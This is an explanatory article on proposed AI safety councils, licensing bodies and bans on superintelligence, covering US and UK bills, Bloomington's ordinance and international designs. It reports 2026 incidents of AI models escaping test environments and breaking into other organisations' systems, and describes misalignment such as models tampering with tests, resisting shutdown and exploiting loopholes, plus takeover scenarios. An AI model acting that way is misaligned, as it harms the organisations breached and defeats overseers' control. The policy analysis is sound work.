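# AI safety councils and global bans on AI: the proposals and the case against them

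## What is proposed, and the risk it is meant to meet

AI safety councils and bans on AI are two responses to the fear that the most advanced artificial intelligence could do harm that no company or government could undo. A safety council is a standing body that advises on advanced AI, sets standards for it, licenses it or can veto it. It may sit inside a company, within one state or above several. A ban is a legal bar on developing some class of AI, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. Temporary pauses, and agreements to stop only if something specific happens, fall between councils and bans. In the autumn of 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had before them bills to ban "superintelligence", and one American city council voted for its own ban.

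### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A system at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years, so any law that uses the term needs a way to update which systems it covers.

One way to define an advanced AI system is by the amount of arithmetic used to train it. In training, developers run large amounts of text and other data through a model and gradually adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head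 of a new federal department would adjust that threshold every year. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. Compute appeals to people who draft laws because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But compute doesn't measure ability directly, and better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

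Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. How far is unsettled, and drafters have set different thresholds. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas summarize their bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their definition includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, set a considerably higher threshold. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that the council's definition covers technology "vastly outperforming any human" and improving itself autonomously.

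A system that does the work of a decent accountant, translator and programmer, but no better than they do, arguably falls under the congressional wording and clearly falls outside Bloomington's. Press reports add to the confusion, with Indiana Public Media also calling the Bloomington measure a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as able as a person across most tasks. A law against AGI would cover systems much sooner than a law against superintelligence.

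Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. It can arise because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than specifying its goals directly, and the model may find an unintended way to score well. If a developer rewards a model for writing software that passes its tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but advocates of bans are concerned about a system capable enough to conceal the tampering, or to resist being shut down because that would stop the tampering.

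Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If each generation of systems shortens the work needed for the next, people who planned to decide about superintelligence later may miss their chance. Dave Rollo, the Bloomington councilmember who wrote the city's ordinance, told Indiana Public Media that AI already does a growing share of the training of new AI, and that superintelligence would appear once that share reached essentially 100 per cent. This is conjecture, since fully automated research would still need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and any of these might hold it back.

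### The dangers the proposals answer

The proposals respond to at least three dangers, though people on both sides tend to speak of "AI risk" as one thing. A measure that suits one of these dangers may do nothing to reduce another.

Loss of control is the danger that a misaligned system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. It can happen without a malicious user. It can also begin during training or testing, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late.

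In misuse, by contrast, the system does exactly what someone asks, such as breaking into a hospital's network or helping to make a weapon. Checks before release and limits on who gets access help reduce this risk. A halt on new training helps much less, because models already in circulation remain available. Under the pause in the House bill, as The Standard describes it, developers could not train or modify the covered systems or deploy unreleased ones, but people could apparently go on using those already released.

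Competition between states is another risk. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military or economic lead from advanced AI has reason to hurry, to accept thin safety testing, and in the extreme to threaten the rival before it gains that lead. A council inside a company can do little about this, and a ban in one country might make it worse. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the objection that the congressional bill, as a purely American law, might give competitors overseas an advantage. The sponsors have seen this problem, since their bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against the development of superintelligence elsewhere.

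These dangers can also call for opposite policies. A country that stops developing AI for fear of losing control of its own systems may worry that it has handed the lead to a rival, but speeding up to keep the lead raises the chance of losing control.

### Sorting the proposals

To understand what a proposal would do, it is more useful to ask who decides, what the measure covers, how long it lasts and what happens to violators than to rely on labels such as "council", "moratorium" and "ban".

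The congressional bill is a useful source of examples because it combines several types of measure. It would set up an advisory board of experts and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and further approval before deploying them. The bill would also pause advanced development while the department got ready, and would permanently ban superintelligence. It contains no conditional treaty, which is an agreement between states to halt development only if a stated warning sign or capability appears, so the table's row for that measure gives the general form instead of an example from the bill.

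| Type and example | Who decides | What it covers | How long it lasts | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel: the bill's AI Advisory Board | The department that receives the advice | Scientific and technical questions about AI | Standing body | Nothing; advice binds nobody |
| Licensing body: the bill's Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department | Advanced models, at development and again before deployment | Standing body | Loss of authorisation to operate; forfeiture of assets |
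| Pause: the bill's halt on advanced AI | Congress | Systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations | Until the department has its staff and its safety rules | Forced dissolution for companies; up to 20 years in prison for individuals |
| Conditional treaty: general form | The member states | The systems or training runs that the treaty names | From the warning sign until the states agree to resume | Whatever penalties the states have agreed |
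| Prohibition: the bill's ban on superintelligence | Congress, with the department enforcing | Superintelligence, on the bill's definition | Permanently | As for the pause |

Councils and bans are less opposed than the public argument suggests. A ban needs a standing body of some kind to judge whether a given system is superintelligent, and a licensing body that refused every application would amount to a ban. It is also unclear how long a ban would last. The bill's pause has no end date, and its length would depend in part on how fast a government can hire. An open statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which could take five years or never happen.

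### How the subject became political

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its Statement on AI Risk was a single sentence, a format that David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than a hundred professors of AI. Among the signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of three AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

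An open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments had appeared shortly before. The statement proposed no remedy, which is presumably why people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Some commentators suspected that it was public relations, or an attempt by large firms to shape the rules that would govern them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing the warning from people who had invested billions in the companies concerned, and other sceptics wanted attention on harms that AI was already causing. The list of names is good evidence that serious worry was common among specialists in 2023, but it does not measure the risk.

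Three years later, advocates of a halt could point to several incidents. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from third parties' test environments and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a test set-up error gave the model internet access.

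Sanders' office described these incidents as AI systems escaping control and cited them as the reason the country needed his bill. A sceptic could call some of them bad security, since in Meta's case a person's mistake made the incident possible. Both descriptions seem fair. A configuration error explains how a model got onto the internet, but not why it then broke into someone else's computers. All the incidents took place in testing, which a licence required only for release would not cover.

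The pressure grew in November, when Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's choices over the next year would strongly affect what followed. Common Dreams took his post as an implicit response to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona and one of the bill's original backers, replied that a pause and a ban could not wait until 2027. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, and he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Wang made a milder request than Ansari, urging the industry to put safety first and to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable.

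### What exists in December 2026

By early December 2026 no national government had enacted a ban on superintelligence. The US House and Senate versions of the bill, both from late September, were still in committee, and Sanders intended to revive the legislation when the new Congress met in January. The executive branch was moving in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing before the release of new models, The Standard notes. In the UK, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban that the MP Alex Sobel had introduced as a private member's bill. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

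Bloomington went further than either legislature, and may be the first city to pass such a measure. On 4 November its council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to ban the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within the city limits. The council had already softened Rollo's draft by removing possible fines for users and a clause that would have required 95 per cent of eligible voters to approve any repeal.

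Rollo told Indiana Public Media that the ban is not currently enforceable because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He also did not think a fine of $2,500 a day would matter to OpenAI. He hoped that hundreds of cities would pass similar laws, forcing higher-level legislators to take the matter seriously, and that a local law might meanwhile give individuals grounds to sue. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks AI needs regulation but called the ordinance "pointless". He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong" that doesn't specify which drugs those are, and suggested that the city start with things it controls, such as its road cameras and its purchases of digital technology.

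The mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that she was concerned about its effect on the local research economy and doubted the city's legal authority. She also asked how the city could enforce the ban without monitoring private digital activity. She did acknowledge risks from AI systems, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). At a council meeting the evening before the veto, Rollo had said that local firms and the university were not using the technology he wanted to prohibit. After the veto, he said he hoped to work with Thomson on a version she could sign. The council could next vote to override the veto on 2 December and needed six of its nine votes, one fewer than the ordinance had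 won in November. If the override succeeded, Bloomington would have a law that its author regards as unenforceable for now.

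## Safety councils and other bodies to oversee AI

Supporters of AI oversight bodies want an institution that, unlike a city council, has staff who can test AI models and can revise its definitions every time the technology changes. Their proposals range from a panel of scientists that publishes reports to a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

### The case for a standing body

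A company that builds a dangerous system pays only part of the cost if something goes wrong. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion but carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, far more than the release would earn. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. That is half of what it stands to earn, so the release looks worthwhile to its managers even though it is a bad bet for the world.

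Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that the externalities of advanced AI cross borders. Someone on another continent can use a model to design a chemical weapon or write malware, and an accident in one country can hurt people in the next. Strict rules at home therefore give a country only limited protection against lax rules elsewhere.

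Competition makes this worse. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay from July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race that includes his own company, with the technology advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. A developer that spends three more months testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so managers who would like to test for longer have reason to want a rule that binds their rivals too.

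Customers can't correct this by choosing carefully, because they have no way to judge the systems. The developers themselves may not know what they have built. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. Supporters of oversight also doubt that anyone should take a developer's word on safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recalls a comparison by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Blix thought people trust the inspection notice in a lift partly because the building's owner didn't write it.

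All this might justify a strict law just as well as a standing body, but the argument for a body in particular is about timing. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei invokes the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is young, and that the technology is hard to control by the time they are plain. He thinks a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. Amodei now wants binding rules because he believes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved that frontier AI threatens computer security. He expects biological risks to follow soon.

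A standing body can begin with light rules and tighten them as evidence comes in, whereas a legislature that acts only once has to guess which dangers will matter. This helps only if the body tightens the rules in time, and critics doubt that a body close to the industry would.

### Advice

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to a UN notice of June 2026, the panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

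The panel works to a timetable and doesn't need a new model or an accident to prompt a report. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a full one in 2027, with shorter briefs on particular subjects. *AI explained*, from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel cannot prohibit anything, and governments can ignore its findings, so no one needs the power to overrule it.

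The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the safety of children, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. According to the UN release of 1 July 2026, it also identifies a problem for governments, which need evidence to act well but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The inability to rule out such harm is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not establish how probable the harm is, which readers need to know to decide whether to support a licence or a ban.

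Ho and colleagues had suggested a similar body in 2023, called a Commission on Frontier AI, but were only moderately hopeful about it. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A recent IPCC assessment had 234 scientists from 66 countries and could draw on 14,000 papers, whereas there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. They also worried about politics, because governments nominate the IPCC's experts and government representatives approve key documents line by line. The UN panel's members serve as individuals, which should make their findings more independent, although governments may feel less committed to conclusions they did not help write.

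The panel presented its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum for discussion, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at 2,200 people from more than 100 countries. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that officials wanted the forum to complement existing efforts rather than centralise them. Military AI is outside its mandate, so it cannot deal with much of the competition between states that makes governments reluctant to slow down.

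The ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance found four areas of emerging agreement. The first two, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also lists human rights and the protection of children as recurring themes. For many of the countries present, getting access to AI is more pressing than losing control of it. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, ten months after its first session. That may be a long gap for AI, since Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated.

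### Standards and certification

Ho and colleagues sketched three other institutions besides the Commission, and only one of those would oversee anybody.

The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that could not otherwise afford it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does with vaccines. Membership could be a reward for accepting safety rules. But a system useful enough to be worth sharing may also be too dangerous to spread. The proposed AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, as the CERN physics laboratory does, and give them computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse access because a visitor could copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

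An Advanced AI Governance Organization would oversee AI by setting safety standards, helping countries adopt them and perhaps checking that they had done so. The checks could range from countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to inspectors visiting data centres. It is harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive checks. International standards take a long time to write, so Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first. They leave open whether companies and campaign groups would sit on the body alongside governments.

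Trager and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, developed this idea into a detailed design. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies or models. The closest precedent is in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the international standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly there therefore has a strong reason to supervise them properly.

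For AI, member countries would punish an uncertified country by banning imports of products whose supply chains include its AI. They could also refuse to export AI chips to it. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to impose these trade restrictions in order to be certified themselves. Punishing a rule-breaker usually also hurts the country that does it, so each country would rather leave the job to others. Under this requirement, members would punish rule-breakers by default, and a member that spared one would risk losing its own certificate.

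Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one very large market left, other countries might drop the condition too, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse. They also accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can see where an aircraft comes from, but can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an uncertified model.

To earn its certificate, a country would have to run its own licensing system. In the version that Trager and colleagues outline, national regulators would license:

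- models that take more than about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the congressional bill;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.

The first and last of these numbers are roughly consistent. Running at top speed, 1,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, while a site with 100 would need nearly four months. Someone could split a training run among several small sites, so licensed data centres would have to report customers who train frontier models. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the threshold for models as better methods reduce the computing needed.

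The IAIO's board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and states both with and without frontier AI. It might reserve seats for whichever countries are most advanced at the time, as the IAEA does. Trager and colleagues do not settle whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, because the major powers have diverging interests in AI and one might use the body to learn about a rival's companies. For the same reason, national regulators would normally inspect their own companies, though a small country could ask the IAIO to do it. The IAIO's review would begin with a country's regulatory system. Its strongest sanction would be to withhold a certificate, so it could not compel a government willing to lose the trade. It would also cover only civilian AI.

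A treaty could instead create an oversight council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024 through the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In a framework convention, states usually agree on general aims and leave most of the binding detail to later protocols. A council under such a treaty would presumably gain powers only as its members agreed to them. A later draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, includes a US-China executive council.

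### Licences and vetoes

Amodei would give a government the power to stop a particular model. He compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if badly made, and cites the FAA as an example of how to regulate it. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party for four dangers: attacks on computer systems, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, or reverse it if it had already happened.

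The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei also worries that the veto could be abused, so he would limit it to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government would make the final decision, though an American developer could presumably challenge it in court.

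Hassabis would start more gently, with a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, FINRA is an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

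A model would qualify for review if it scored above set levels on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model in the US market would have to pass them, whatever its country of origin. Hassabis says the body could be "ratcheted up" if the danger grew, and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

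Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the main disagreement is whether the government alone should have the final say. Amodei's proposed agency could block a release from its first day. Hassabis's proposed body would not have that power until its voluntary stage ended, and even then a private organisation would run the tests under federal supervision. If the body copied FINRA closely, its federal supervisor would approve its rules and could overturn its disciplinary decisions.

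Amodei and Hassabis also disagree about whether a computing threshold or benchmark scores should trigger a review. A company that finds a more efficient way to train may build a dangerous model below Amodei's computing threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks could catch that model, but only after it was built, and a company that wanted to avoid review could try to keep its scores low. Hassabis expects companies to want the "Frontier Lab" label for its prestige. That seems plausible while the label carries few obligations, but less so once it brings a compulsory test. A law could use both the computing threshold and the benchmarks.

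The idea of an AI version of FINRA spread quickly in 2026. A contributor to Lawfare proposed one in April, Google published its own version in June, and Hassabis's essay followed on 14 July. He told Axios that he wanted the body working within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Executive Order 14409 is compatible with a voluntary body, but not with Hassabis's compulsory stage or Amodei's veto.

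### One model and two kinds of body

Heron is an imaginary model that a company plans to train with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Once trained, it will be extremely good at breaking into computer networks, but nobody knows this yet.

Suppose first that the company is in a country with an IAIO certificate. Before training Heron, it must describe its methods, data and hardware to the national regulator. The regulator can refuse to license Heron or the company, and a licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed project. Any of these refusals would prevent Heron from being trained. If training goes ahead, the company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, and the regulator controls access to the finished model.

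The IAIO does none of this work and never has to examine Heron. If the national regulator ignores the standards and allows Heron, the IAIO can withdraw the country's certificate, and the other members then close their markets to products that depend on that country's AI. But Heron keeps running, and the government may decide that a model with its abilities is worth more than the lost trade.

Under Amodei's system the company can train Heron without asking anyone, but must submit it for testing because it is over the threshold. The testers discover what it can do to a network, and the government blocks its release. The company's staff may still be able to use Heron on the company's own computers, since the veto covers only deployment. Suppose instead that the testers miss the danger and it emerges a month after release. The government can order the company to withdraw Heron, which works if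 customers reach it through the company's servers, but not if the company has published the weights and thousands of people have downloaded them.

In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the testers would have up to 30 days to test Heron. They could warn the company, but the company could still release it. In the compulsory stage, Heron would have to pass the tests before the company could deploy it in the United States. The company might still offer it abroad unless other countries adopted the same rule.

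Like the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, Heron might cause harm during testing, before anyone applies to release it. A training licence could at least set conditions on where and how the company tests it.

### A single permitted laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a system might become dangerous quickly during training, so somebody has to watch the training constantly and be able to abort it. They think this requires a single institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI.

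Member countries would order cloud computing companies, which rent out data centres, to refuse any outside training run above a set size. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a size at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Heron would be thirty times over the limit, so the company could not legally train it. Members would also track advanced chips and withhold both the chips and the equipment to make them from countries that did not join or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could carry on as before.

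Inside MAGIC, researchers would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs that they could prove safe. They would build more capable systems only after that, and if they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The early products would be scientific results, perhaps new medicines, which members would share. The laboratory would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and forbid them to work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a site such as Singapore, because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

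The proposal acknowledges several drawbacks. If better methods let people train powerful models with less computing, the limit on computing has to keep falling, and enforcement reaches more and more ordinary users. A monopoly would probably also slow safety research, which benefits from many groups trying different approaches. The proposal considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be less secure. A ban works better the more countries join, but every additional country with access to the research is another route by which secrets might escape. The proposal would therefore let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work.

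Their historical example for secrecy is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people while the US military hid its purpose from the public. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union during the war, and a laboratory with the world's only advanced AI would interest spies at least as much.

Hausenloy and colleagues would select MAGIC's researchers for expertise, after checks on security and conflicts of interest, while considering the balance of countries. They describe no governing board and no one with the authority to overrule the laboratory. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) go a little further and have world leaders and AI experts decide when development is safe and beneficial enough to proceed, but they don't explain what happens if the two groups disagree. Leaving this authority unclear is a serious omission for an institution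 that would hold the only legal copies of the most powerful technology in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues also do not claim to have shown that governments would accept MAGIC. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then building a treaty on those bans.

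## The case for banning superintelligence

MAGIC would let one laboratory keep building more capable AI. Andrea Miotti, who helped write that proposal in 2023, now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Miotti made the group's case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Persuasion. Some aggregators wrongly credit the essay to Francis Fukuyama, who has a column in the same magazine.

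Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the argument its bluntest form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. That wording leaves room for a safe superintelligence built some other way, by people who understood AI far better. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote MIRI's draft treaty and explained the thinking behind it. The argument, most of which Miotti shares, goes like this:

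1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe.
3. A failure would be global and irreversible.
4. No company or country can end the race by stopping alone.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit superintelligence everywhere until someone can show how to build it safely.

### The premises

The argument that superintelligence is coming soon rests on recent progress and on AI companies' stated aims. Scher and colleagues point out that in about five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* suggests that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

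Forecasts like these are guesses, but the argument depends only on a realistic chance that superintelligence will arrive early, because governments take years to write laws and treaties. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio recalls that most AI researchers, including him, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away. He adds that a company that trained one system as good as the best human AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that these copies might get from human-level AI to superintelligence in months.

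The second premise is that developers make these systems without fully understanding how they work. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model did something or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Miotti's Persuasion essay cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

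Careful instructions may not solve this. Bengio imagines an AI with a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which it must satisfy while it pursues G. If G is hard to reach within S, the AI has reason to look for a reading of S that permits actions that would help it reach G, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a statute. An AI told to win a contract without lying might say only true things that lead the customer to a false conclusion. Legislators can close a loophole after a company has used it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many such chances with a superintelligence.

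The third premise is that a misaligned superintelligence might permanently take away people's ability to correct the mistake of building it. By contrast, Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted wars and even engineered diseases. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, wrote in Asia Times that the danger comes from mismatched goals rather than malice. For example, a system told to end climate change might remove humans because they emit greenhouse gases.

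In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares developing superintelligence to the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Browne is right that this should worry people, though the lack of a calculation doesn't show how large the risk is.

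Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also stopped, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Each competitor can therefore reason that its own restraint would change little. Elon Musk has indicated that he is competing because he thinks superintelligence would happen without him.

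Finding a way to control superintelligence wouldn't necessarily end the race either. As Miotti observes, a rival company could still rush ahead without using it. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the policymakers they meet in Washington tend to assume that the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the head of Google, who considers the risk of extinction fairly high but expects humanity to rally as the risk rises.

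### How sure a supporter has to be

People who want a ban disagree widely about how likely disaster is. Two employees of AI companies endorsed the congressional bill for different reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should take that risk.

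Scher and colleagues work at the institute most closely associated with the view that superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction, but their case for a treaty doesn't depend on that view. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments take strict precautions against dangers, such as nuclear accidents, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

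This second argument needs much less. Suppose someone has built a superintelligence, and that extinction would then require four things:

- it is misaligned;
- nobody notices and corrects this in time;
- it is able to overpower humanity;
- what it does with that power kills everyone.

To be 95 per cent sure of extinction, a person would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each of the four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each step 80 per cent should put the chance of extinction at 41 per cent, and at 57 per cent each the chance is just over 10 per cent. A critic who finds one weak step can therefore refute the claim of near-certainty without refuting the case for a ban. With eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, not counting anyone born later.

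But a ban is harder to justify if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent than if extinction is nearly certain. If it is nearly certain, the benefits of superintelligence hardly matter, because nobody would live to enjoy them. If the chance is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance of some other outcome, which could include great advances in medicine. Supporters then have to show that a ban would lower the risk by enough to justify delaying those benefits. Bengio answers that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later. Humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, though some people would die waiting for the cure.

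The 10 per cent figure may also not be the right number. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Bengio cites a median of 5 per cent from a December 2023 survey, and accepts that such estimates are subjective and shouldn't drive policy by themselves.

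Some sceptics compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to act on even a minute chance that God exists. Bengio replies that 5 per cent isn't minute, and that the losses needn't be infinite for the ordinary weighing of risks to apply. This seems right. Lowering the probability from 10 per cent to 5 per cent halves the expected loss, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

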